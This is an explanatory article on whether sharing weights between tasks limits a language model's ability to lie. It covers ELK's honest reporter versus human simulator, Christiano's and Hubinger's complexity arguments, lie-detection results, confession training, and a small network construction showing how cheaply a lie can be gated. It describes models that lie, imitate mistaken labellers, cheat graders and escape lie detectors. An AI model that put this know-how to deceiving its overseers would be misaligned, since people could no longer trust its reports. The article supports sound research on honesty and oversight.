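# Can sharing weights between tasks limit a model's ability to lie?

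## What does it mean to predict and report with the same weights?

Weight sharing means using one set of parameters for more than one task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the same parameters for a very wide range of tasks. The parameters that let a model work out the capital of Australia also produce the sentence it gives to a person who asks. Some AI safety researchers hope that this limits a model's ability to lie. They argue that a network that must compute the truth to predict well would need an extra mechanism to tell people something else, and that this mechanism might be hard to learn or easy to spot. The opposite worry is that dishonesty learned on one task spreads through the shared parameters to all the others.

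### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so the same weights produce different activations for different questions.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes the activations at each token. After the last layer, an output head (unrelated to attention heads) turns the activations into an answer, which in a language model is a probability for every token that could come next.

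A network can have several output heads. Scott Alexander's lay essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Training rewards one head when black wins and another when white wins, and both heads draw on everything the network has learned about chess. A chatbot usually doesn't need separate heads, because its tasks arrive as text. The same weights and output head handle both "Translate this" and "is this true?", and only the prompt determines which task the network does.

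One set of weights can do many jobs because of how developers train it. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. That text includes translations, arithmetic, gossip and court testimony, so a single objective covers many tasks, and a computation that helps with several of them is worth reusing. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call it a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that generalisation comes from shared computation. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, mostly through examples of good answers and rewards for preferred ones.

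Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, and experimenters often use it to make a model that lies. One version that needs fewer computing resources leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For a weight matrix W in the model, the adapter adds two thin matrices A and B, and the network computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000, less than 1%. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is in place, however, it acts on every input, so it too is shared between tasks.

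Researchers often study a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from them, such as the truth of a statement. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the model's answer. Showing that the network uses the information takes an intervention such as ablation, in which researchers switch a component off, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and see how the output changes.

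### A lie and an error

Suppose a driver asks an assistant whether a bridge is open, and the bridge is closed. One model computes from the traffic data that the bridge is closed, but answers "open". Another misreads the data, computes that the bridge is open, and also answers "open". Only the first model has lied, because its report (what it tells the driver) contradicts its world model (the part of its computation that works out what is or will be the case). The second model has made an error, but its report agrees with its world model.

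A lie is a report that contradicts what the model represents as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) similarly defines lying as asserting something you believe to be false. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) also requires the statement to be false in fact. This extra condition matters only when a model asserts something that it believes is false but is actually true.

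The definition is hard to apply because it refers to something inside the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) handles this by first eliciting a model's belief and then pressuring the model to contradict it, which separates honesty from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

Some false statements are neither lies nor errors. Cooney and colleagues discuss an example from Smith and Chughtai (2025) of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may still represent the sky as blue and be lying, or it may now represent the sky as green and be mistaken. It may also have learned a reflex, a link from question to answer that involves no representation of the sky's colour. An experimenter who sees only the output cannot tell which of these the training produced.

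Real models can encode information that their answers contradict. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B read blog posts and commit to a guess about each author's gender. They selected 34 answers that were persuasive but wrong. A probe on the model's activations from before it began writing its reasoning recovered the correct gender in 74% of these cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and the probe was trained on correct labels, so the result shows that the activations carried the information, but not that the model believed one thing and chose to write another.

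### The argument as four premises

The argument that shared weights limit lying has no standard version. The one below combines parts from several authors who wrote for different purposes, and some of them doubt the part taken from their work.

1. To predict well, a model needs an accurate world model.
2. When the model reports, it draws on the same weights, and therefore on the same world model.
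3. A lie needs extra machinery, kept apart from the machinery of honest prediction, that holds on to the truth and puts something else into the report.
4. Training disfavours this extra machinery, or the machinery leaves traces that people can find.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) draw the link between prediction and knowledge in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If the system predicts the footage correctly even for plans that involve tampering with the camera, its computation must somewhere reflect the tampering, and in that sense the system "knows" about it.

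This is convincing for a model that predicts what cameras will show, but it needs more care for a model that predicts text, because people write many false things. In Alexander's essay, a language model asked what happens when you break a mirror answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander supposes that the same model would call this a superstition if asked whether it is true. Both answers are good predictions of what a person would write next. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it for representing both the world and what people say about it, and the premise does not determine which of these a report will be based on.

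Christiano and colleagues connect shared weights to a shared world model by picturing the reporter as a second output head that reuses all the predictor's work in figuring out what is going on. At first sight, they found it plausible that the most natural way for this head to answer questions would be to translate the predictor's understanding into words, but they then describe cases where it would instead imitate a human labeller.

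An ordinary assistant has no such second head, but evidence suggests that it keeps using what it learned in pretraining. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one position at a time, and recorded where this pushed the model's verdict towards "TRUE". This gave a map of where each model holds the relevant fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Copying activations from the pretrained model into the post-trained one also nearly always worked. The reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had added new representations. The study tested ordinary assistants on simple statements,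 so it is weak evidence about models trained to deceive.

Two tasks can also share weights without sharing much information, because a single attention head often does several unrelated jobs. Hopkins and colleagues give a case where this could matter. A model sees a multiple-choice question with a star next to one option, picks the starred option, and then explains the choice by talking about the subject matter. If the process that writes the explanation receives no information from the process that followed the star, the explanation is false but conceals nothing, even though both processes use the same weights. Hopkins and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why their lie detectors failed, but they did not test it by looking inside the model.

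*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the fullest defence of the idea that lies need extra machinery. The report is about whether models might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. An innocent person asked about the night of a murder can simply remember it, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. Similarly, an honest model can rely on its world model where a deceptive one must do additional work, and Carlsmith allows that this work may require additional machinery in the weights. The amount of work depends a great deal on the lie. Changing "closed" to "open" when telling one driver about the bridge seems to take very little work, but sustaining a false account of it through an hour of questions from an engineer seems to take much more.

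*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) provides a small piece of evidence that lying takes an extra step. When a model was instructed to lie about the capital of Australia, its middle layers partly assembled the lie at the formatting tokens just before the reply began. But the argument needs lying to be kept apart, which is a stronger condition than being an extra step.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern statement of the claim about training. They and others at OpenAI train a model to follow its answer with a second output, a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty about the answer. Their main justification is that "telling the truth is easier than making an elaborate lie". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on the task. But even if a false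 confession would also fool its grader half the time, an honest confession earns more reward if it convinces the grader more than half the time. A model that has cheated is well placed to meet that condition, because it can show how it cheated.

Sharing weights matters little in this calculation, because the same comparison of rewards would apply to a separate network that wrote the confession after reading the answer. According to Barak and colleagues, sharing does let the confessing model use attention to reach the activations from its original answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They say they do not yet know how much this improves confessions. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning is probably a real disadvantage, but one that could easily be lost in the noise of training.

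### Three different conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and it is worth keeping them apart because they do not stand or fall together.

The most ambitious claim is that sharing weights makes a model less likely to learn to lie in the first place. This requires all four premises, with the last one in its demanding form, where training is sensitive enough to the extra machinery needed for lying to select against it. It also requires that graders not reward pleasing falsehoods so often that the reward outweighs the modest disadvantage of that machinery.

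Another conclusion is that lies are easier to detect. This doesn't depend on what training favours. A model could learn to lie easily and still be caught, so long as the truth remains somewhere in its activations while it lies, or the lying leaves a recognisable trace. Smith and Chughtai note that researchers often name detecting strategic deception as a main use for methods that look inside models, since a capable deceiver might behave exactly like an honest model. The results so far are mixed. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors using activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie. For models fine-tuned to lie, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

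The remaining conclusion, that honesty trained in one place spreads to others, rests almost entirely on a stronger version of the premise about sharing. Two kinds of report must share both a store of facts and whatever determines whether those facts reach the output. The premise about separate machinery doesn't support this conclusion and may even weaken it, because if a model's lies to customers and its lies to auditors ran on different parts of the network, training away one kind would leave the other untouched. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) offers some evidence that honesty spreads. Training models to admit their mistakes also made them more likely to disclose hidden objectives, in settings far from the training examples. However, the experimenters had written those objectives into the prompt, and they caution that objectives acquired through training might behave differently. The premise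 about sharing also doesn't favour honesty in particular, since a mechanism that can spread honesty from one output to another can spread deceit in the same way.

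## Can a shared world model make honest answering easy to learn?

In the summer of 2021, a few months before the report on the guarded diamond, Paul Christiano described two models that the same training could produce. They share almost all their computation, but only one answers honestly. In that training, a model receives video of the recent past and answers questions about what happens next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" People watch the later footage and write down the answers, and the model is trained to match them.

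The honest answerer, which Christiano called the intended model, works out what will happen and translates it into words. The imitator, which he called the instrumental model, also works out what will happen, but uses this to predict what the labeller will write. Suppose someone blackmails Alice out of sight of the camera. Both models may infer the blackmail, because it explains what Alice does next. When asked, the honest answerer mentions it, but the imitator contradicts its own world model by giving the answer of a labeller who noticed nothing.

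Christiano saw two reasons why training might produce the imitator. Labellers make mistakes, and the imitator matches those mistakes while the honest answerer doesn't. The imitator may also be simpler. A world model that can predict Alice can predict the labellers too, so the imitator needs little more than a pointer to the model's prediction of what the labeller will write. The honest answerer needs many rules to connect the model's internal concepts to natural language.

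### Counting the bits

The argument relies on a simplicity prior, the assumption that among models that fit the data equally well, training favours those with shorter descriptions. Each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability. Real networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step and doesn't literally work like this, so the numbers below only illustrate the argument.

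Christiano supposed that the world model takes N bits, where N is about a trillion, an honest head takes 10,000 bits, and an imitating head takes 1,000. The honest answerer then takes N + 10,000 bits and the imitator N + 1,000. The 9,000-bit difference is less than a hundred-millionth of either total, but it makes the imitator 2^9,000 times more probable. Sharing the world model doesn't narrow this gap, because both models include the same N bits.

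The honest answerer specifies language twice, once in its head and once in the world model, which contains people who speak. Christiano's idea was to use the head's description of language to help specify those people. If that worked, the model would have to specify language only once.

The proposed training therefore gives one world model two heads, an honest one and an imitating one, and sets the weights in two stages. The first stage sets both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage sets the rest of the world model, but keeps a result only if the two heads agree on the training questions. Christiano assumed here that the labellers had answered those questions correctly. Without the agreement rule, the second stage would take another N/2 bits, for a total of N + 11,000, more than either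 model would take alone.

Suppose stage two has 1,024 equally likely results, so specifying one takes 10 bits. If the heads agree in only 4 of them, specifying one of those 4 takes 2 bits, so the rule saves 8 bits. If the heads agree in all 1,024, the rule saves nothing. In general, the number of bits saved is −log₂ of the fraction of results in which the heads agree.

Two imitating heads always agree, whatever people the world model contains, so they save nothing. An honest head and an imitating head rarely agree. The imitating head looks up what the people in the world model would say, and if stage two has filled those people in at random, they use words at random. They match the honest head only if they happen to use language correctly. Christiano supposed that this happens with probability 2^−10,000, the same as the chance of drawing a correct honest head from the prior. The rule then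 saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

which is what the plain imitator costs.

The 10,000 saved bits measure how rare correct language is among the possible people, not the gap between the heads, which is only 9,000. The saving exactly cancels the length of the honest head only if that rarity matches it. A world model that simulated physics from the big bang until language evolved would produce competent speakers without help from the honest head. Agreement would then be unsurprising, and the saving would shrink. Christiano accepted this, but expected to handle such cases by combining the method with other techniques.

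For a neural network, distances between weights take the place of bits. Let θ₀ be the weights before training, θ₁ the weights after stage one and θ₂ the final weights. L(θ₂) is the log probability that the network assigns to the labellers' answers, C measures how much the heads disagree, and λ is a large constant. Leaving out scaling factors, training looks for the θ₁ and θ₂ that maximise

L(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ)) dθ.

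The integral adds up all the second-stage weights θ that would have made the heads agree. When there are few of them, the integral is small, so the last term, its negative log, is large and raises the score. This term represents the saving. Computing it exactly would take a full training run inside every training step, though Christiano was fairly optimistic that alternating small steps could approximate it.

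Even if all this works, Christiano believed the method could at most remove the bias against the honest answerer, not create a bias in its favour. Training can always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other, so he expected to recover at most the bits spent on the honest head.

### Tipping the balance

To give the honest answerer an advantage, Christiano proposed labelling questions in two ways. In the simple process, a person at the scene answers. In the complex process, people try to find the truth using camera footage and other witnesses' answers, perhaps with help from AI assistants. A small dataset contains questions that the simple process gets right. A large dataset adds some questions that the simple process gets wrong and the complex process corrects. The two heads have to agree only on the small dataset, but the head that gives the final answers has to fit the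 large one.

An imitator of the complex process would fit both datasets, so it can be ruled out only if it is more complex than the alternatives. Christiano supposed that it takes 2,000 bits to specify, because it has to predict AI assistants that may be as large as the model itself. The possible pairs of heads then compare as follows.

| Answering head | Other head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total beyond N |
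|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simple imitator | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | Complex imitator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Complex imitator | Complex imitator | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Complex imitator | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Complex imitator | Simple imitator | at least 2,000 | under 1,000, by assumption | over 1,000 |

A simple imitator can't be the answering head, because it gets part of the large dataset wrong. In the simplest remaining pair, an honest head gives the answers. Christiano described the assumptions behind this as "somewhat-heroic", which seems fair, because the small dataset has to be easy enough for an ordinary witness to get everything right, yet rich enough to determine all of correct language use.

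Mistaken labels could still undo the advantage, because the effect of the data grows with the number of labels while the prior stays fixed. Suppose the honest answerer gives each mistaken label a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the imitator gives it a probability close to 1. Each mistaken label then reduces the honest answerer's advantage by about 10 bits, so a hundred of them cancel a 1,000-bit advantage. Christiano's main suggestion was to have people compare pairs of answers and record a preference only when they are confident. He also pointed out that many errors are harmless. For example, if a chair is hidden from the labeller and the model hasn't detected it either, the wrong count doesn't push training towards imitation.

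### Hubinger's attacks

Evan Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of work with Christiano, tests the proposal as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender describes a prior that should favor the honest answerer, and the attacker looks for an unintended model with a shorter description.

Hubinger first asked whether the two stages are necessary. A world model that contains people already has a lot of information about language, and an honest head might reuse it. Hubinger thought this could very plausibly close the gap without any special training. This is the most favorable argument here for weight sharing, but it depends on how the world model represents people. If it represents them neuron by neuron, an honest head has no easy way to extract what words mean. If it has a higher-level component that turns a person's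 beliefs into sentences, that component also includes the person's biases and errors. The shortest way to reuse the component is to copy the errors too, and the resulting head behaves like the imitator.

Hubinger therefore assumed that the gap is real and criticized the two-stage method. One problem, which he called bit-splitting, is that the arithmetic assumes the world without people, plus the people given that world, is no more complex than the whole. Christiano measured complexity by squared distance, which favors spreading every change across both stages, because one move of 10 counts as 100 while two moves of 5 count as 50 in total. Real networks may not behave like this. If complexity grows in proportion to distance, both options count as 10 and splitting has no advantage. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but suggested looking for networks that can grow during training with a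 penalty only proportional to their size.

The composition problem is more general. Agreement between heads is only one of the tests that stage one can impose on stage two. An imitator could instead require the world model to be logically consistent, which might save a large number of bits, S, so that it needs only about N + 1,000 − S. The honest answerer may impose both tests, but consistency may already determine part of how people use language, and the agreement test can't save those bits again. If the overlap is V bits, the honest answerer needs N + 1,000 − S + V bits, which is V more than the imitator. Hubinger suggested imposing the tests in rounds, so that the consistency test could also shorten the description of the honest head, but he had not worked this out in full.

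Dataset conditioning is an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose the imitator's test requires the world model to predict one part of every training video from another part. This almost forces the world model to be correct, including how it represents people and their language, and the test takes few bits to specify because the method already supplies the training set. The agreement test can then save almost no more bits. Hubinger judged this probably the most damaging attack on the original proposal.

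The proposed fix is to apply the test to all possible inputs instead of the training set, with a second network searching for inputs that fail it. An imitator can then no longer require accurate predictions of real data unless it has a short procedure for recognising real data, and Hubinger argued that recognising it should take about as much information as the world model. Digital signatures are an exception, because a short test could require accurate predictions for any document signed with a particular key. If the searching network has access to the training set, it can supply real signed documents, which again teach the model how people write. Keeping the training set from the searching network solves this in theory, but may make the method impossible to implement.

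The patch also creates a new problem. People give wrong answers on unfamiliar or misleading inputs, so the honest and imitating heads should disagree there. The method therefore needs a further check so that it requires agreement only on questions a person should be able to understand. This leads to what Hubinger called the "rocks for brains" problem. Some of the people that stage two might put into the world model understand nothing. No question passes the check for them, so agreement is never required and the agreement test passes automatically. If describing such a person takes 50 bits, at least 1 in 2^50 of the possible results passes, so the test can't save more than 50 bits, while the honest head needs 10,000. The limit holds even though a model with such a person in it would fit the training data badly, because the saving depends only on how hard the test is to pass, and the possibility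 of these people makes it easy to pass.

A related attack keeps the honest head but distorts how the world model represents people. How someone would behave after living for a million years is complicated to specify and never comes up in training. A world model in which people never choose to live that long is therefore simpler, and its heads agree more easily. Christiano had worried about a similar problem. He wanted to hold the honest head's answers fixed while training adjusts the weights towards agreement, so that training couldn't produce agreement by simplifying the world model.

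In the final part of the post, Hubinger turns this idea into a prior. The model has two answering heads and a guard that determines when they must agree. Training draws the weights repeatedly, and the comparison takes the honest answer from an earlier draw, so changing it in a later draw has no benefit. Hubinger calculates that this gives the honest answerer a factor-of-two advantage over event avoidance, and further rounds might increase it. However, one step requires sampling models uniformly, which is probably impossible for a neural network. The rocks for brains problem also remains unsolved, though Hubinger suggested addressing it with a check that doesn't refer to people, such as whether a question concerns a basic fact about the world.

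A commenter on the post objected that an open question has many true answers, and that choosing the most useful one requires knowing what the person asking cares about. An honest head that chooses well may therefore end up doing something close to predicting people. More careful accounting would not answer this objection. Christiano replied that feedback could target answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, and that debates could settle which answer is best once the model answers closed questions reliably. This narrows the goal to questions such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the later report on eliciting latent knowledge adopts the same restriction.

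### A reporter that reads the predictor

If the imitator gets its knowledge of people from the world model, an obvious defence is to keep that knowledge out of the world model. Christiano considered this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* and doubted that it would work in every case. A model trained on people's answers may be able to infer from them how people see the world, and he distrusted any method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes how a model could use what it infers, by generating the video that its world model predicts and then working out what a person would conclude from it.

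In the report by Christiano and colleagues, the reporter is a second head on the camera predictor. For simplicity, they picture the predictor's knowledge as a Bayes net, a web of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, and a person's knowledge as another, smaller net. The honest reporter, their "direct translator", maps the predictor's variables onto the person's. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and reports whether that is inside the vault. The imitating reporter, their "human simulator", uses the person's net to infer an answer from only the predicted video and the planned actions. If the robber has left a convincing image on the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

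Better labels don't reliably separate an honest reporter from one that imitates a human. A person could tamper with the camera deliberately and then label the result truthfully. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning possible within a human view of the world, because that reporter can detect any trick a person could have thought of. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for penalties that would make the honest reporter easier to learn. They rejected a penalty if they could describe even one plausible predictor for which training would still favor the imitator.

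**Complexity.** This imitator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the honest reporter needs only a translation, so a penalty on complexity should favour honesty as long as the translation is smaller than the human model. The translation can become the larger of the two because only its size depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues make this precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only totals for large blocks of cells and think in terms of a few objects that move and collide. To find an object, the honest reporter has to store its whole pattern of cells, so the reporter's description grows in proportion to the pattern. The rules that people use for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the imitator is simpler once the objects are large enough.

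A penalty on computation time could favor the honest reporter, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the imitator has to reason through the person's net from the beginning. This advantage could grow as predictors do more computation, but it disappears if reasoning in the person's net takes little enough time. Looking up the answer in a predictor with 10^13 variables may mean consulting a very large number of them, whereas the time needed to imitate a person need not grow with the predictor. Very hard problems don't necessarily favor the honest reporter either, since neither reporter could read an encrypted message. Still, Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample more hopeful than the ones before it, because a well-chosen dataset might make honest reporting faster.

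They also tried penalising reporters that depend on results from late in the predictor's calculation. The predictor computes the diamond's location before the final image, so the honest reporter can stop earlier. The penalty fails if a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only when certain to go unnoticed, because the predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft takes place.

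**Working with many predictors.** This penalty comes directly from the two-stage proposal. An honest translation fits one predictor, and a small change to that predictor's variables turns its answers into nonsense. The imitator reads only the video, so it works with many predictors. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to testing a suspect Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon, because someone who translates it just as fluently was probably never translating. An honest reporter contains so much information about its predictor that its weights could also help to specify the predictor. But an imitator can memorise what its predictor looks like and output nonsense whenever a spot check finds a mismatch. This requires little memorising if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of many atoms under the same few laws could be.

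**Consistency.** The remaining penalty compares answers across many situations. Suppose that when the security system's plan includes some harmless-looking step, there is a 49% chance that the system is tampering with its own sensors, and that people don't know this. The predictor gives the diamond a 50% chance of looking safe. An honest reporter gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stopped the robber. A person who sees the diamond on camera finds these two explanations equally likely, so the imitator gives 25% for each. It also gives a 0.5% chance that both happen, although the chance would be about 6% if they were independent. A penalty could target this odd correlation. But an imitator could search for such correlations and adjust its answers to remove them, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that for some predictors this would still take less work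 than translating.

These counterexamples show that a penalty isn't guaranteed to work. They don't show that ordinary training usually produces the imitator, and Christiano and colleagues said that several of their methods might work in practice. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Work since 2021

Later work has partly moved from asking which reporter is simpler to asking what feedback would reward honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions depend on what it observes and affect what follows. They use these diagrams to define exactly what a hidden variable is, what honesty is, and how a goal can go wrong outside training. Besides the impossibility result in the title, they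 show that under certain circumstances developers can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training. People who can't see a hidden variable will often be unable to give correct feedback about it, so this condition is hard to meet in the cases that worried Christiano.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get around this by training a language model on feedback of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is. In deployment, the method asks the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This resembles Christiano's use of simple and complex labels, and it seems open to the same worry. A model could learn to predict what better evaluators would say and extrapolate to an ideal one, without ever reporting what it has computed itself.

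Experiments also suggest that the knowledge an honest reporter would need can survive training that rewards something else. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found representations of the truth that persisted in contexts where a model had been trained to output something different. Without any labelled examples, standard anomaly detectors could flag when the model's answers stopped tracking the truth. This supports the assumption that the world model stays available, but doesn't show that training would find the head that reports it.

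### What sharing does on its own

In these arguments, the honest answerer and the imitator both reuse the world model's computation, so sharing alone doesn't favor either one. The imitator also weakens the premise that lying requires extra machinery. It contradicts its own world model without keeping a separate record of the truth or planning to deceive, and by Christiano's count its program is 9,000 bits shorter than the honest answerer's.

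Sharing weights may even make it easier for a reporter to learn to imitate human answers instead of answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues thought it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with a predictor would reuse the predictor's model of people. They warned against sharing parameters with the predictor so that the reporter could learn from fewer examples, because this could bias it towards imitation. They also considered whether modelling people in the predictor might instead favour the honest reporter, whose account of how people answer questions could shorten the predictor's description. They were sceptical, because an imitating reporter also gives a complete account, in fewer bits. They expected such uses of sharing to amount to "treading water".

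The best theoretical argument for sharing is therefore that it saves an honest reporter time. The reporter can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already computed, which saves more time when those conclusions are harder to compute. This is an advantage only if training rewards speed and imitating people is slow.

For a language model, the honest head and the imitator may be more closely matched than they are in Christiano's numbers. His honest head needs a long description because it has to connect an alien world model to human words, and pretraining on text has probably built much of that connection. But the text also includes people's mistakes, so pretraining has probably built much of the imitator as well. If both are mostly in place before post-training begins, the size of the weight change needed to answer from one or the other matters more than the length of their full descriptions.

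## What does a lie cost a network that already computes the truth?

Once a network has computed the truth, it can lie by adding a step that changes the answer. For a single yes-or-no fact, one extra unit can be enough.

### One extra gate

Suppose a network has worked out whether a bridge is open and holds the result as a bit t, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. A context bit c is 1 where the network lies and 0 everywhere else. Two hidden units can then produce the report. Both use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

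h₁ = ReLU(t + c), h₂ = ReLU(t + c − 1), report = h₁ − 2h₂.

| Truth t | Context c | h₁ | h₂ | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When c = 0 the report equals t, and when c = 1 it equals 1 − t. The honest answer and the lie both use the same t, so the network needs no second record of the facts. The unit h₁ only adds t and c. Transformers have direct connections that carry activations past each layer, so they could drop h₁ and report t + c − 2h₂. They would then need only one gate, h₂, which is active when t and c are both 1 and inactive otherwise.

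The network needs a gate only because it lies in some contexts and is honest in others. If it lied in every context, it could always output 1 − t, which takes only a change of sign and a constant.

The example also suggests that a network may not need to retain the truth in order to lie. The hidden units have the same values, 1 and 0, whether the network truthfully reports an open bridge or falsely reports one, so someone who could see only those two units couldn't tell whether the report was true. The truth is more likely to survive in a transformer, because each layer adds its results to the existing activations instead of replacing them, but a later layer can still cancel it out.

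The calculation takes c as given, but for many lies, computing c is the hardest part. It takes almost no computation when a system prompt instructs the model to lie or a user states an opinion before asking a question. If c stands for "this person has no way of checking", the network has to model the person and what they can find out. Open questions require further computation because, while a bit has only one opposite, a question like "Which route should I take?" has many false answers, and only some of them are believable.

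The calculation also covers only one question. Suppose the driver also asks whether traffic is crossing the bridge and whether there is a river under it. A gate at the end of the network that flips every answer would give an answer about traffic that fits the lie, but it would also answer that there is no river. A gate placed earlier could change the stored fact before the network computes what follows from it. What the network has learned about open bridges would then produce most of the false story. The network would still have to suppress or reconcile with the lie any other facts that point to the truth, such as a report of a repair crew on the bridge. On this picture, the extra computation a lie requires depends mainly on how much of the network's other information contradicts it.

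### Gradients that conflict

Learning a lie might also disrupt what the same weights do for honest answers. Researchers who train one network on several tasks call this interference, and they usually study it through gradients. A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve that task fastest. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, so that a small step along either one makes the other task worse.

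Suppose a network has two weights. The gradient for honest answers is (1, 0) and the gradient for lies is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, −0.6. Training on both tasks moves the weights by the sum of the gradients, (0.4, 0.8). For a small step, a task's progress is the dot product of its gradient with the step, so honest answers gain 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.4 and lies gain −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each task would gain 1 if the network trained on it alone.

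This slows both tasks down, but both still improve. If one gradient is much longer, the other task can get worse. With a gradient of (−1.8, 2.4) for lies, the summed step is (−0.8, 2.4), and honest answers get worse by 0.8. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does serious damage only when the gradients also differ greatly in size and curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes so quickly that a step helps the dominant task less than expected and harms the other more.

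Their remedy, gradient surgery, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the lopsided example, the gradient for honest answers becomes (0.64, 0.48), the gradient for lies becomes (0, 2.4), and honest answers now gain 0.64 from the combined step instead of losing 0.8. Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks. An ordinary shared network learned fewer than half of the skills in a set of 10 and in a set of 50. With surgery, it learned all 10 and about 70% of the 50. Separate networks eventually matched these results, but needed about 2 million more samples for the small set and 15 million more for the large one. On an image benchmark split into 20 tasks, a shared network with surgery reached 71% accuracy, against 67.7% for separate networks. So the shared weights could hold all these tasks, and much of the difficulty came from how the network was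 trained. But surgery isn't always the right correction. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that the method's success depends on handling the tasks in random order, which suggests that the conflicting part of a gradient is sometimes useful.

The conflict between honest answers and lies can disappear when the input indicates which task the network is doing. Let t be +1 for open and −1 for closed, and let the report be w·t, where w is a single weight. Honest answers require w = 1 and lies require w = −1. At w = 0, the two tasks' gradients are equal and opposite, so w stays at 0 and the network learns neither task. Suppose we add an input c, which is 1 when the network should lie and 0 when it should be honest, and a weight v, so that the report is (w + c·v)·t. With w = 1 and v = −2, the network gives every honest answer and every lie correctly, and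 both gradients are zero. The tasks conflict while training moves the weights towards these values, but not once the weights reach them.

Yu and colleagues' general set-up includes such a cue, a code for the current task that the network receives with its input. They also tracked conflict as a network learned to reach for an object and to press a button. The harmful combination was common before the network learned the second task. With surgery, it became less common as soon as the network started to succeed.

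Interference therefore works against lies that have no recognisable cue. If graders reward a false answer to one question and a true answer to another that looks the same, the conflict remains. Sycophancy, by contrast, has an obvious cue in the user's stated view, so training can separate flattering answers from honest ones fairly easily.

### Room for both answers

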